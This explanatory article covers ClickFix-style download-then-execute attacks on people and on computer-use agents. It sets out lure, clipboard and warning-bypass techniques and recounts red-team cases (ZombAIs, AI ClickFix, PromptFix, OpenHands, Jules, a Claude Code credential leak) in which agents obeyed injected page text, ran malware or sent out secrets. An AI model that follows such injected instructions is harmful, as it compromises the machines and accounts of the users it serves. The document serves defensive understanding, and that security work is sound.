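# Download-then-execute attacks on computer-use agents and their users, including ClickFix

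## What a download-then-execute attack is

In a download-then-execute attack, the victim downloads a malicious program or script and runs it. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the victim's software, only an operator who will carry out these steps. The operator used to be a person, but can now also be a computer-use agent. These agents are AI systems that use screenshots, a mouse, a keyboard and often a command line to operate a computer for a user who may not be watching.

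The attack has four steps.

1. Lure. The victim comes across a page, dialog, message or file that supplies a reason to act, such as a document that will not open or a test for robots.
2. Fetch. The payload, meaning the malicious program or script itself, travels from the attacker's server to the victim's machine.
3. Permission to run. The victim gets past whatever stands between a file and a running program: a warning box, a setting on the file, an approval prompt.
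4. Run. The payload starts, with the rights of the account that launched it.

The order can shift, and some attacks squeeze several steps into one keystroke.

### One page, two victims

For example, a visitor opens a page that is supposed to hold an invoice and instead sees an error message with a button to repair an out-of-date document viewer. In the older version of this trick, the visitor can stop at several points, because they must click the repair button, double-click the installer that the browser saves, and dismiss a Windows warning before the installer runs.

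ClickFix, the most common form of the attack against people, has the victim run a command instead of an installer. *ClickFix Attacks*, a public advisory from the University of Florida, describes web pages that tell Windows visitors to press one key combination to open a system dialog, another to paste, and then Enter. On a Mac, the page tells the visitor to open Terminal, the program for typing commands to the system, and paste there. The instructions often avoid the word "paste". In the university's Mac example, the copy button copies different text from what the page displays. The pasted command can both download the payload and start it, so by pressing Enter the person permits both steps before either happens.

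An agent can encounter the same page. Its user has asked it to open the invoice and copy the total into a spreadsheet, and is now doing something else. The agent receives an image of the error message. If its model treats the repair as part of the task, the agent clicks the button and opens the downloaded file, or it opens a terminal and types the command from the page. On Linux, a downloaded file normally cannot run as a program until somebody marks it as executable, but an agent with a command line can do that too. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a threat analysis from Microsoft, describes this as code execution by composition. Downloading a script, writing it to disk and opening a tool that runs it can each pass for ordinary computer work. The harm comes from the sequence, so a check that looks at one action at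 a time can approve every step.

### How an agent operates a computer

The model inside an agent controls a computer only through another program. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who connect the company's Claude models to a desktop, describes the process. The developer's program sends the user's task to the model, which replies with a request for an action, such as taking a screenshot or left-clicking at specific pixel coordinates. The program performs the action on a real or virtual machine and sends back the result. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches its limit on turns.

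*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) puts the loop into two lines:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | cₜ, yₜ)

Here s is the state of the computer, a is an action, and T is what the computer does in response. The model π picks the next action from the context c, which holds the task and the history so far, and from the feedback y, such as the latest screenshot. In the threat model that Jones and colleagues use, the attacker can write web pages, linked files and other content that the agent will come across, but cannot alter the model or the platform around it. All of the attacker's content reaches the model through y.

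Anthropic now lets the model return several actions in a single turn, which the developer's program runs in order. The model can therefore click on a terminal window, type a command and press Return with no new screenshot in between. Because a batch can complete a multistep operation within one turn, Anthropic tells developers who ask a human to confirm consequential actions to ask before each action.

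### Clicks and commands

Some agents have only a mouse and a keyboard, while others also have a shell, a program that runs text commands. A mouse action produces a new picture of the screen, while a shell command produces text and an exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. Many current systems have both mouse and shell control. Anthropic's starting example includes a shell tool alongside the screen tools, and *CUA-Master* (2026) describes an agent that can switch between clicks and shell commands from one step to the next.

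A shell command gives a defender more to inspect before anything happens than a click does. The command is a line of text, so a program between the model and the machine can find the address it downloads from and detect that the result goes straight to an interpreter, a program that runs scripts. A click is sent as a pair of coordinates, such as (450, 320). Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Confused Deputy* that these mean nothing without the screenshot, so rules about tool names and arguments cannot tell a click on "Cancel" from a click on "Install". They propose a separate classifier that examines the patch of screen under the cursor along with the model's stated reasoning, but concede that it misses harmful typed text, including terminal commands.

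That gap is a problem because an agent without a shell tool can still open a terminal window and type a command into it. The typing action contains the command's text but doesn't show whether it is going to a terminal or a search box, so a defender has to match the keystrokes with the screen. An agent on a full desktop can run the same commands through the screen, where the defender sees them less clearly, so *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* seems to overstate the difference for such agents when it calls command-line actions far more consequential than screen actions.

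In a middle case, the model writes code that operates the interface. OpenAI supports structured mouse and keyboard actions, but for its GPT-6 Astra model it recommends having the model write code, which the developer's program then runs. The code can be read before it runs, and one script can contain loops, conditions and many actions. However, a script made up of clicks at coordinates is as hard to interpret as the clicks alone. The screen-driven agents in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) work this way, issuing every click and keystroke as a line of Python.

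*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests with hostile web pages, distinguishes agents confined to a web browser from agents that can reach local files and a command line. A browser-only agent can still leak data or send messages, but it has far less opportunity to run a program. Jones and colleagues caution against relying on this limit, since developer consoles and file-access features inside the browser can provide a way to run code.

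### Why text on a screen can work as an order

An agent that obeys the fake repair notice has fallen for an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions placed in content it reads that it follows as if they came from its user. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model treats that line as an order even though the whole CV was supposed to be data.

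Developers have largely fixed a similar weakness in older software, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. The fix is to pass the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database can never interpret those contents as a command. Language models have no such separation. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the text of a web page all enter one stream, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some labels priority. David C argues that these measures impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not have, and that the problem may never be completely fixed.

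Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the missing boundary inside the models. They wrapped identical web text in the labels that mark who is speaking (such as user, tool or the model's own reasoning) and trained a small classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in which every passage carried the user label. It still classified passages in the style of the model's reasoning as reasoning, at 85% on average, against 2% for user text, so the style had overridden the label. In a further test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

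The gardening conversation was a case study on one small open model, and the experiments used text rather than screenshots, so applying the result to words in an image is an inference. That inference is consistent with advice from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic warns that instructions on web pages or in images may override the user's. It has trained Claude to resist such instructions and by default runs classifiers on screenshots to flag likely injections, but it still tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data. OpenAI advises treating everything on the screen as untrusted.

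An injection can be visible and still look harmless. In the scenarios that Cao and colleagues built, the hostile text appears openly in a pop-up, an email or a chat message. A person would usually spot it, but the user has delegated the task and is not looking. The attacker can plant the text in a shop listing or an ordinary email without breaking into the site. Cao and colleagues also found that agents were more likely to adopt a malicious task when it was close in meaning to the user's own. The repair notice may therefore be an effective lure, since repairing the viewer looks like a step towards opening the invoice.

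### What the payload does once it runs

A running payload can usually do whatever the account that launched it can do. On a person's computer, that may include reading documents, saved passwords, and the browser cookies that keep websites logged in. The University of Florida tells victims to take the machine off the network, then use another device to change every password they have used or stored on the affected machine. On an agent's machine, what the payload can reach depends on what the agent's operator has connected. Jones and colleagues list access tokens and environment variables, settings where programs often keep secret keys, among the things an attacker would want from such a machine.

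Remote control lasts longer than theft, which can be over in seconds. To give the attacker control, the payload typically contacts a command-and-control server, the attacker's machine that sends orders to infected computers. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, shows an attack that runs a command on the computer controlling the phone. According to the paper, in a real attack that command could download and run a remote script or open an interactive session for the attacker. A payload can also wait to be contacted. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025) records an agent installing a small background program that listens on an unusual network port for the word "hello".

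Many payloads also try to persist, meaning they arrange to start again after a reboot. This can give the attacker weeks of access to someone's laptop. It gains the attacker little on a virtual machine that the operator deletes after each task, though the attacker still has any credentials already sent from the machine.

### Download marks and reputation checks

Operating systems put an obstacle between downloading a file and running it. On Windows, this begins with the Mark of the Web, a label recording that a file came from the internet or another untrusted place. Browsers add the label when they save a file, and Outlook adds it when someone saves an attachment (Stevens, 2025, *Mark of the Web*). The label is stored in a hidden stream attached to the file. When the user opens the file, Windows checks the label and may show a warning or block the file.

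For programs, the mark also triggers a reputation check. *SmartScreen Application Reputation, with Pictures* (2023), a blog post that a Microsoft Defender engineer last updated in September 2026, describes this check. SmartScreen, Microsoft's reputation service, looks up the file's digital signature and its hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents. It lets files with a good reputation open without interruption, blocks known malware, and shows a warning for unknown files, which the user can override unless a policy forbids it. Adding a single byte to a malicious file changes its hash and moves it from "malicious" to "unknown". Antivirus software instead scans the file's contents and monitors what the program does.

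A double-clicked installer triggers all of these checks, but a pasted command can avoid them entirely. A command on the clipboard is not a file, so it carries no mark. The script it downloads has a mark only if the downloading program writes one. *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022), guidance from the same blog, explains to software makers how their programs should do this. If a command-line tool doesn't write the mark, Windows has no mark to check. An interpreter can also run a script directly from the network without the script ever being saved as a file. Even a marked file may run without a warning, because Windows ties the warnings to ShellExecute, the function that runs when someone double-clicks in the file manager. The command prompt and PowerShell, the two standard Windows shells, launch programs through a different function, which triggers neither the warnings nor the reputation check.

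Agents on Windows also bypass the SmartScreen warning when they launch a payload from one of those shells. If an agent double-clicks the file instead, the warning appears, but the model sees it as one more screenshot, with a way to continue behind "More info". The Linux desktop that Anthropic describes for Claude does not have SmartScreen.

The reputation check doesn't cover plain text files. The file types it covers are mostly programs, scripts, installers and shortcuts. Leaving out text files makes sense for human readers, because opening one only displays its text. But an agent may read the same file as setup instructions and follow them, downloading and running code itself.

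## How ClickFix persuades people to run malicious commands

Criminals designed ClickFix for human victims. Before it, attackers who broke into websites often showed visitors a fake browser update to download and open. According to Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026), ClickFix, which researchers first documented in late 2023, evolved from that trick. Browsers had become better at stopping suspicious downloads, and a pasted command avoids their checks.

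*From Clipboard to Compromise*, a June 2024 report by the email security company Proofpoint, describes three sets of attacks that began within about six weeks of each other. On 1 March 2024, a spam distributor that Proofpoint calls TA571 sent more than 100,000 emails to thousands of organisations. The attachment opened a page that looked like Microsoft Word and reported a missing extension, with a "How to fix" button that copied a command. In early April, hacked websites in a fake-update campaign called ClearFake began telling visitors to install a "root certificate" by the same method. In mid-April, Proofpoint found other hacked sites with an overlay about a faulty browser update. It named this activity ClickFix, which later became the name for the whole technique. The payload's address soon went offline, so the overlay could not infect anyone for a few days, until ClearFake's code replaced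 it on 15 May.

In March 2025 MITRE gave the method its own entry, Malicious Copy and Paste, in its standard catalogue of attack techniques. That date comes from *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026), a Hacker News article that the security company CTM360 wrote about its own research. State hackers also use the method, and Recorded Future lists APT28 and a North Korean group it calls PurpleBravo among them.

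### Reaching the page

*Think before you Click(Fix)* (Microsoft, 2025) describes three main routes to a ClickFix page: phishing emails, malicious advertisements, and websites that attackers have hacked or built.

The first email campaigns attached the fake page to the message. Attackers later switched to links, which they can disguise. In June 2025 one group posed as the US Social Security Administration, sending emails from a hacked Brazilian domain with genuine links to the agency's social media accounts. The "Download Statement" button led to a Google advertising address, which forwarded the visitor to the fake site. Security training often teaches people to hover over a link to check where it goes, but anyone who did so here would have seen Google's address.

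Advertisements can reach far more people. In April 2025 Microsoft observed a campaign on free film sites, where pressing "play" opened a scam page in a new tab. One of these pages was a ClickFix lure. Microsoft estimated that the advertising network behind the campaign could send tens of thousands, possibly hundreds of thousands, of visitors to scam pages in a single day.

A hacked website probably raises the least suspicion, because the victim chose to visit it and may have used it before. In one group's attacks from March 2025, the real page appeared briefly before a fake check that the visitor was human replaced it. CTM360 counted more than 17,000 infected web addresses that served fake Cloudflare checks, and about 3,000 were still active when it wrote.

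The attackers' code on those sites makes the visitor's browser look up the lure's address in a contract on the Polygon blockchain, a public ledger that no hosting company controls. During one day of analysis, the contract pointed to three different lure hosts, while the code on the hacked sites stayed the same. In the sample that CTM360 studied, the lure's server also filtered visitors. It served the lure to Windows users but not to phones, and hid it from repeat visitors for 90 days. A site owner who investigates a complaint may therefore see a normal page.

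### The fake check and the clipboard

Early lures imitated software errors, such as a browser crash. Recent ones usually imitate a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep out automated visitors, particularly Google's and Cloudflare's versions. A CAPTCHA needs less explanation than an error message because visitors don't have to be convinced that something is broken, and they already accept that a website may set them an unusual task before letting them in.

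Some attackers work to make their lures believable. On fake Booking.com pages, Recorded Future found an image puzzle that asked visitors to select every photo containing a bucket. The same photos appeared in the same order on every page, so the puzzle tested nothing, but it gave visitors a believable first step to complete before they saw the instructions to paste a command. Another group began imitating the accounting software QuickBooks in January 2026, at the start of the US tax season. Recorded Future believes with moderate confidence that the group chose this timing deliberately.

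Microsoft says these lures appeal to people because they tend to solve minor technical problems themselves. Proofpoint stresses that the page presents a problem and its solution together, so the visitor can act without considering the risk. Both explanations are plausible, but they are based on analysts' study of the lures rather than experiments on people.

Some ClickFix pages copy the command to the visitor's clipboard without their knowledge during a fake verification check. Microsoft analyzed a fake Cloudflare page whose checkbox belonged to a second page embedded in the first. When the visitor ticked the box, a script showed a spinning animation and sent a signal to the main page, which copied the attacker's command to the clipboard. The visitor then saw the instructions. TA571 removed the words "copy" and "paste" from its lures, since the victim doesn't need to know that the clipboard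 holds anything. Other pages display the command and ask the visitor to copy it.

Security software can detect little at this stage because ordinary websites use the same browser function for their "copy" buttons, and attackers can encode the command in the page in many ways. Antivirus programs also have difficulty inspecting the clipboard. Proofpoint concludes that defenders need to block the page before the visitor sees it.

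### The paste

On Windows, attackers have mostly had victims run the command in either PowerShell or the Run dialog, a small box for starting programs by name. According to Proofpoint, each has a drawback for the attacker. PowerShell takes more steps to open, but a single right-click then pastes and runs the command, leaving the victim no time to read it. The Run dialog takes four clicks or key combinations in total, but the victim sees the pasted text and may cancel.

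Attackers have largely settled on the Run dialog. Microsoft suggests that Windows Terminal's warning about pasting several lines at once may have put victims off. It also thinks attackers are counting on most people not knowing what the Run dialog does. An office worker may not realise, as an administrator would, that the three simple instructions are a request to run code.

Attackers also often include a phrase such as "I am not a robot" in the pasted text, with a made-up verification number. Someone who glances at the box before pressing Enter may think this confirms the check they have just completed.

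Mac users get instructions for Terminal instead. Recorded Future found lures that imitated a macOS storage clean-up, where a technical-looking command might seem reasonable.

### What the command fetches

The Run dialog accepts at most 259 characters, so attackers usually use the pasted command mainly to fetch longer code. The command does this through a legitimate program that comes with the operating system, most often PowerShell. Others include curl, which downloads files, and mshta, which runs scripts packaged as small web applications. Recorded Future found the same pattern in all five groups of ClickFix attacks it studied. The victim enters a scrambled command, a built-in tool interprets it and downloads code from the attacker's server, and that code runs in memory.

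To security software, ClickFix looks much like ordinary administration. CTM360 points out that a logged-in user is pasting a command into a signed program that every machine has, as administrators routinely do. There is usually no attachment for an email filter to inspect. Programs that monitor a computer's activity can catch the attack but miss many cases. In early 2025, Microsoft saw users run ClickFix commands on thousands of devices a month, even with this kind of monitoring switched on.

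Many ClickFix attacks soon leave files on disk, and each file gives security software another chance to detect the attack. CTM360 also writes that ClickFix gets in without a file on disk, which may be true of the first few seconds. In the QuickBooks attacks, the first script saved a second one to a temporary folder. The second script downloaded an archive, unpacked the remote-control program NetSupport RAT from it, and set the program to start with Windows.

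Other attackers split the attack into several steps to make it harder to follow. A campaign against Portuguese organisations, which Microsoft first saw in May 2025, used three scripts in a row, a hidden scheduled task and a restart before it tried to load its final payload. In the copy that Microsoft examined, the attackers had disabled the line that downloaded the payload. One ClearFake script tried to read the computer's temperature and quit if it got no reading. Many of the virtual machines that analysts use to study malware don't report a temperature.

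The Mac version has to get around the quarantine attribute, Apple's mark on downloaded files. In a campaign that began in late May 2025 and imitated the US cable company Spectrum, the pasted command kept asking for the Mac's password until the victim typed it correctly. It then downloaded the payload, used the password to remove the quarantine attribute, made the file executable and ran it. The page was unfinished and showed Mac users the instructions for Windows.

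The payload Microsoft sees most often is Lumma Stealer, which steals information such as saved passwords. Other payloads give the attacker remote control or install more malware. Proofpoint traced one ClearFake command that could lead to five families of malware on the same computer. Recorded Future lists ClickFix-style lures among the methods ransomware operators relied on in the first half of 2026.

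### FileFix, CrashFix and ConsentFix

Attackers have changed individual steps in this chain and kept the rest. FileFix changes where the victim pastes. Help Net Security's *ClickFix is changing the economics of social engineering* describes it as an attack through the address bar of File Explorer, the Windows file manager. Many people who have never opened the Run dialog use File Explorer every day. The article also mentions PromptFix, a related attack that targets AI tools.

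CrashFix attacks, which Microsoft (2026) identified in January 2026, crash the victim's browser and then offer a malicious command as the repair, whereas ordinary lures describe a fault that does not exist. ESET's *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) traces one case to a fake ad blocker called NexShield. Phishing messages and advertisements sent people to its page in the official Chrome Web Store, where positive reviews made it look trustworthy. The extension waited 60 minutes after installation before causing trouble, so that the victim would be less likely to connect the two. It then reported an error, offered a scan, and displayed a security warning with instructions. The same message returned whenever the victim restarted the browser, until they removed the extension.

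According to Help Net Security, researchers at ReversingLabs argue that people are more likely to comply when their browser has actually stopped working. Unlike an ordinary ClickFix page, the extension also gives the attacker a foothold in the browser before the victim pastes anything.

In ConsentFix, the victim pastes a web address instead of a command, and the attacker takes over an account without running a program. The attack exploits OAuth, a standard that lets an application use somebody's account without learning their password. During a normal sign-in, Microsoft's service sends the browser to an address that contains a temporary code. The application exchanges this code for a token, which gives it access to the account. In ConsentFix, a fake human check tells the victim to copy that address and paste it into the attacker's page. The attacker then exchanges the code for a token and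 uses it to enter the victim's Microsoft account.

ConsentFix takes place entirely in the browser, on Microsoft's real sign-in system. A victim who is already signed in may not have to type a password or approve a login on their phone. No program is downloaded or run, so ConsentFix is not a download-then-execute attack, and controls that block unknown programs don't stop it.

### How common ClickFix is

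In Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* (Microsoft, 2025), ClickFix was the most common way attackers first gained access, accounting for 47% of the attacks that Microsoft's Defender Experts team covered in its notifications. Companies selling security products often cite this figure. Phishing accounted for 35% of the attacks, and password spraying, in which attackers try common passwords on many accounts, for 10%. Another 1% began with a software vulnerability.

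CTM360 dates the 47% figure to 2025, but the report covers trends from July 2024 through June 2025, according to Microsoft's announcement of it, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). ClickFix's rapid rise began in November 2024, so the figure includes several months before that rise.

The figure also does not mean that ClickFix caused almost half of all break-ins. The same report has separate numbers from Microsoft's incident response team, which investigates breaches. In that team's cases for the 2025 financial year, attackers got in through social engineering in 10%, phishing in 6%, and visits to malicious or hacked websites in 4%. The team did not list ClickFix separately, but if every case in those three groups had been ClickFix, the total would be 20%. The team could not identify how attackers got in for another 20% of cases. The two teams probably see different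 attacks, since many infections that a monitoring team notices never grow into a breach that needs investigators.

ESET's detections of ClickFix rose by 108% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which ESET counts as December 2025 through May 2026. This figure measures the change in detections on systems that ESET's products monitor, not ClickFix's share of attacks. Japan had the most detections, with 14% of the total.

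The doubling also started from a low point, after detections had fallen from a much higher level a year earlier. From December 2024 through May 2025, ESET's ClickFix detections rose by more than 500% and made up nearly 8% of all the attacks it blocked, according to Help Net Security's *ClickFix attacks skyrocketing more than 500%*. ESET's detections in the first half of 2026 were still below that level. ESET thinks the real total is probably higher, because this count covers only its label for the fake page and leaves out dozens of other detections for the commands and payloads.

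Neither company's figure shows what share of people who see a lure obey it. In 2024 Selena Larson, one of the Proofpoint researchers, told SC Media that the company did not know how many attacks had succeeded. She inferred a "decent infection rate" from the fact that attackers kept using the technique. Investigators have confirmed individual cases. Kroll, for example, found that one victim had opened PowerShell shortly after visiting a ClearFake page that instructed visitors to do so. Microsoft's thousands of affected devices a month show that many people comply, but calculating a rate would also require the number of people who saw the pages.

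### Ready-made kits

Attackers can buy ClickFix kits instead of building their own. Microsoft has seen sellers offer them on hacker forums since late 2024 for US$200 to US$1,500 a month. Sellers also offer single parts, such as the fake page or the command, for a one-time price of US$200 to US$500. ReversingLabs found complete kits priced from $250 a month to $1,800 for a lifetime licence with updates.

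A typical kit lets the buyer choose a language and a design, such as Google Meet or a Cloudflare check. It can show the victim a harmless PDF afterwards, so that the visit seems to have worked. Some sellers also supply fresh domains and offer support on Telegram. Many guarantee that their commands will get past antivirus software, but there is good reason to doubt this sales claim.

In April 2026, researchers at Netskope found the control panel of one such service after its operators accidentally exposed it. This is better evidence of real use than advertised prices, which do not show how many people buy. Help Net Security reports that the panel managed several operators at once and tracked victims' cryptocurrency wallets. ReversingLabs concludes that people who cannot write malware can now run ClickFix campaigns, which would help explain why so many different designs lead to such similar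 commands.

### AI products as bait

Many people now take computer problems to a chatbot first, and attackers have started placing their instructions there. ESET calls this AI-fix. Attackers use page-sharing features in AI products, including Anthropic's Artifacts, OpenAI's Canvas and Microsoft's Copilot Pages, to publish troubleshooting guides for problems that don't exist. Readers who follow the guides carry out the usual ClickFix steps.

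A public Claude artifact helps an attacker gain readers' trust in two ways. The page is on a genuine Anthropic domain, so readers who check the address see a company they recognise, although the domain identifies only the host and a stranger may have chosen all of the text. Readers may also believe that Claude wrote the advice, and ESET thinks people increasingly trust what such tools produce.

Attackers can also impersonate a legitimate product with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular purpose. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Use ChatGPT Custom GPTs in ClickFix Attacks*, reported on 29 September that attackers had done this to trick people into running PowerShell commands. The victim believes they have found the product's own assistant, inside a service they may already use. A chatbot can also answer a hesitant person's questions, which an ordinary lure page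 cannot.

Attackers can abuse shared ChatGPT conversations, which people can open through a public link, in the same way. The command appears as ChatGPT's answer to someone else's question, so a reader with the same problem may assume it worked for that person. The reader can't easily tell whether an attacker steered the conversation to produce that answer.

Fake install pages exploit developers' habit of pasting installation commands into a terminal, which the real instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and many other developer tools require. An attacker can copy such a page and change only the command, without adding a fake error message or CAPTCHA. Never pasting commands from a website would protect most office workers from ClickFix, but it would also prevent developers from installing the genuine product this way. Developers therefore have to judge whether the page and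 the command are authentic, as does an agent that installs software for its user. ESET warns that attackers could easily repackage AI-fix instructions so that agents carry them out automatically.

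## How web pages get computer-use agents to run malicious programs

Well before ESET's warning, researchers had built web pages that got agents to run malicious programs. The best-known early example dates from October 2024, days after Anthropic released Claude Computer Use, a beta product that let its Claude model operate a desktop.

### ZombAIs: one sentence and a link

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether a web page could get Claude to download malware, run it and connect the computer to a command-and-control server, and he describes the experiment in *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red. He set up the server with Sliver, a program that security testers use to imitate attackers, and built a small Linux program that would contact the server when run.

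Text on Rehberger's web page got Claude to run a shell command on the first attempt. Getting Claude to download a program through the shell was harder, because it objected to the untrusted address and to command-line download tools. Rehberger then tried a page closer to what criminals show ordinary users, with a single sentence telling the computer to download a "support tool" from a link and launch it. Claude clicked the link in Firefox and saved the file.

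The sentence did not explain where to find the file or how to start it. Claude worked out both:

1. It looked for the file in the downloads folder and didn't find it.
2. It searched with a shell command and located it.
3. It changed the file's permissions so that Linux would run it as a program.
4. It ran the file.

The computer then appeared in Rehberger's list of connected machines, and he opened a command session on it.

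Claude's earlier objection was to the download method. Both attempts used a stranger's page to put an unknown program on the machine, but Claude probably objected only to the first because a download from the command line looks more like an attack than a click in a browser does. In the third step, Claude also gave the downloaded file permission to run, which downloaded files on Linux lack by default, although the page had not mentioned permissions.

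The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, called Rehberger's page "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work". The attack succeeded even though Anthropic had trained the model to resist prompt injection. Willison quotes the model card for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reports this training but defines prompt injection as a malicious user feeding instructions to the model, whereas Rehberger's instruction came from a web page. The card also recommends using a dedicated virtual machine for computer use, with internet access only to the domains a task requires. An agent restricted this way could not have opened Rehberger's page unless someone had allowed its domain.

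### AI ClickFix: the clipboard and the terminal

In May 2025 Rehberger presented a version of ClickFix for agents at a workshop in San Francisco. He had tested it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the version dated February 2025. As Embrace the Red's *AI ClickFix* explains, ChatGPT wrote the page and he made a few changes to its appearance. The attack went as follows:

1. The agent opened the page and clicked a button on it.
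2. The click started a script that copied a command to the clipboard, and the page displayed its instructions.
3. The agent found the terminal icon on the desktop, with the help of a picture on the page, and opened the terminal.
4. It pasted the command and pressed Return. The command downloaded a second script and ran it.
5. It went back to the page and clicked "OK".

PromptRiskDB's *AI ClickFix*, which reproduces MITRE's case study of the attack, records that the script only opened the Calculator. The script could have run any other program instead.

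The clipboard hides the command from an agent, as it does from a person, until the command is pasted. The model's request to paste contains only a key combination, so a program that inspects the agent's actions before they take effect would see nothing suspicious unless it also read the clipboard. Rehberger reports that the attack also worked well when he displayed the command openly on the page and told the agent to type it into the terminal.

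According to Embrace the Red, Claude rarely refused, and its refusals depended on how closely the page resembled a CAPTCHA. Rehberger guesses that Anthropic trained Claude to hand CAPTCHAs over to the user. If he is right, the refusals had little to do with malware, and the training just happened to cover some versions of the attack. Human victims, by contrast, are more willing to comply when the page resembles a CAPTCHA.

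Rehberger does not report how many attempts he made or how many were refused in either demonstration. The demonstrations prove that the attacks were possible on those two models, but the only indication of how often the attacks failed is the word "rarely".

### PromptFix: hidden text in an AI browser

Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, kept the CAPTCHA and gave the agent a reason to solve it. It tested Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, and published the results in August 2025 in *Scamlexity*, which does not name the model Comet was using.

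In the test, a scammer poses as a doctor's office and sends the victim a link to blood test results. The victim asks Comet to deal with the message, and Comet opens the link and finds what looks like an ordinary CAPTCHA checkbox. Comet should then stop and call the user. But the page also contains text styled to be invisible to people, which the model receives because Comet reads the page's code. The hidden text persuades the agent that it can complete this check for the user by clicking a button, and when it clicks, a file downloads.

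That file was harmless, and the PromptFix demonstration ended with the download. Guardio describes the result as a drive-by download that could have planted malware, which goes beyond what the test showed. Someone or something still had to open the file, and on Windows, browsers normally mark downloaded programs so that opening them triggers a warning. ZombAIs and AI ClickFix, by contrast, got as far as running code.

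Guardio told The Hacker News (2025) that the page also worked on ChatGPT's agent mode. Both agents made the same mistake, but the risk differed because ChatGPT's agent downloaded the file to a virtual machine that OpenAI runs rather than to the user's own computer.

The name PromptFix now has a second meaning. Rebholz's *PromptFix* uses it for an attack in which a person pastes a malicious prompt into their own coding agent. Rebholz relays an account of a February 2026 exercise in which Anthropic's internal attack team emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but one step had the agent read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside website. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attack needed no malicious program because Claude Code already had the access that such a program would have provided. Staff then shared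 the prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it and realised that some internal agents read Slack.

### OpenHands and Jules

Rehberger also tried his attacks on agents that write software. One of them, OpenHands from All Hands AI, can browse the web and use a terminal. He pointed it at the page from the Claude experiment, changing only the program behind the link. The user's prompt asked the agent to visit the page without telling it to follow any instructions there. OpenHands downloaded the program and ran it. Rehberger reports in Embrace the Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* that AI ClickFix then worked on the first try. OpenHands pasted the command straight into its terminal tool, so it didn't need to look for an icon.

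The attack on Jules, Google's coding agent, needed more preparation. Rehberger knew from the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, that it had a tool for running shell commands, so he wrote his lure for that tool. He put the lure in a GitHub issue, a ticket for reporting bugs in a software project. Jules read the issue and made a plan that included the malicious steps. A user could have rejected the plan, but Jules approved it automatically after a delay, which was 20 seconds at first and later 120. Jules had unrestricted internet access, and it then downloaded and ran the malware. Embrace the Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* adds that tasks given later in the same conversation did not trigger a new plan. Rehberger disputes the objection he expects from some readers, that nobody would give Jules such an obviously malicious issue.

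One page worked on two products from different companies, and the general method worked on a third. All three agents could read text written by strangers, reach the internet and run programs without waiting for a person's approval. Those shared permissions seem to explain the results better than a quirk of any one model, although Rehberger doesn't say which models OpenHands and Jules were using.

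Rehberger got little response from either company. He reported the OpenHands problem in March 2025 and got an acknowledgement that month after following up twice. He got no reply to two more messages and published in August, more than 140 days after his first report. He told Google about Jules in May 2025, and his post doesn't mention a fix for the attack.

MITRE added the technique to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in November 2025 under the name "AI Agent Clickbait". The entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) covers deceptive web content that baits an agent into clicking buttons, copying code or opening particular pages, which may lead it to run malicious code on the user's operating system. MITRE rates the technique "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", which means attackers have used it in real incidents. The public evidence comes from researchers, though criminals may already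 be trying such pages undocumented. The technique's page in MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, *AI Agent Clickbait*, so far contains only the definition.

### What people miss and what agents miss

Most ClickFix victims don't recognise what the command does, but a language model can. Claude, for example, objected to fetching Rehberger's program through the shell. Agents should therefore be harder than people to trick into running a malicious command. The successful lures mostly avoided showing the agent a command, either by keeping it on the clipboard or by using a browser download, which doesn't need one.

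Agents do worse at judging where a message comes from. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* gives an example from April 2026 in which an agent has to remove an item from the desktop's list of favourites. A pop-up claims that the system has blocked the change and asks for authorisation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet took it for a genuine system dialog and clicked "Authorize". Claude 4.5 Opus identified the same pop-up as probably malicious and used the real menu behind it, so the image contained enough information for the right decision.

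An agent can also see a warning sign and ignore it because the task doesn't require dealing with it. When Guardio asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart site, the site had plenty of clues that it was not Walmart. Comet searched the page's code for the buttons it needed, whereas a person would have had to look at the page. In some runs, Comet completed the purchase with the saved credit card.

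Some attacks leave no visible sign on the screen. Jones and colleagues placed a button for entering a blog over a hidden payment form, so that clicking the button submitted the form. OpenAI's Operator agent clicked it because its user had asked it to enter the blog and no other button was visible. A person would almost certainly have clicked it too.

Hidden text reaches an agent that reads a page's code, but an agent that works only from screenshots sees what a person sees and should miss it. The ZombAIs sentence was visible on the page, so a user who was watching could have stopped Claude, while a user watching Comet would have seen it tick a box.

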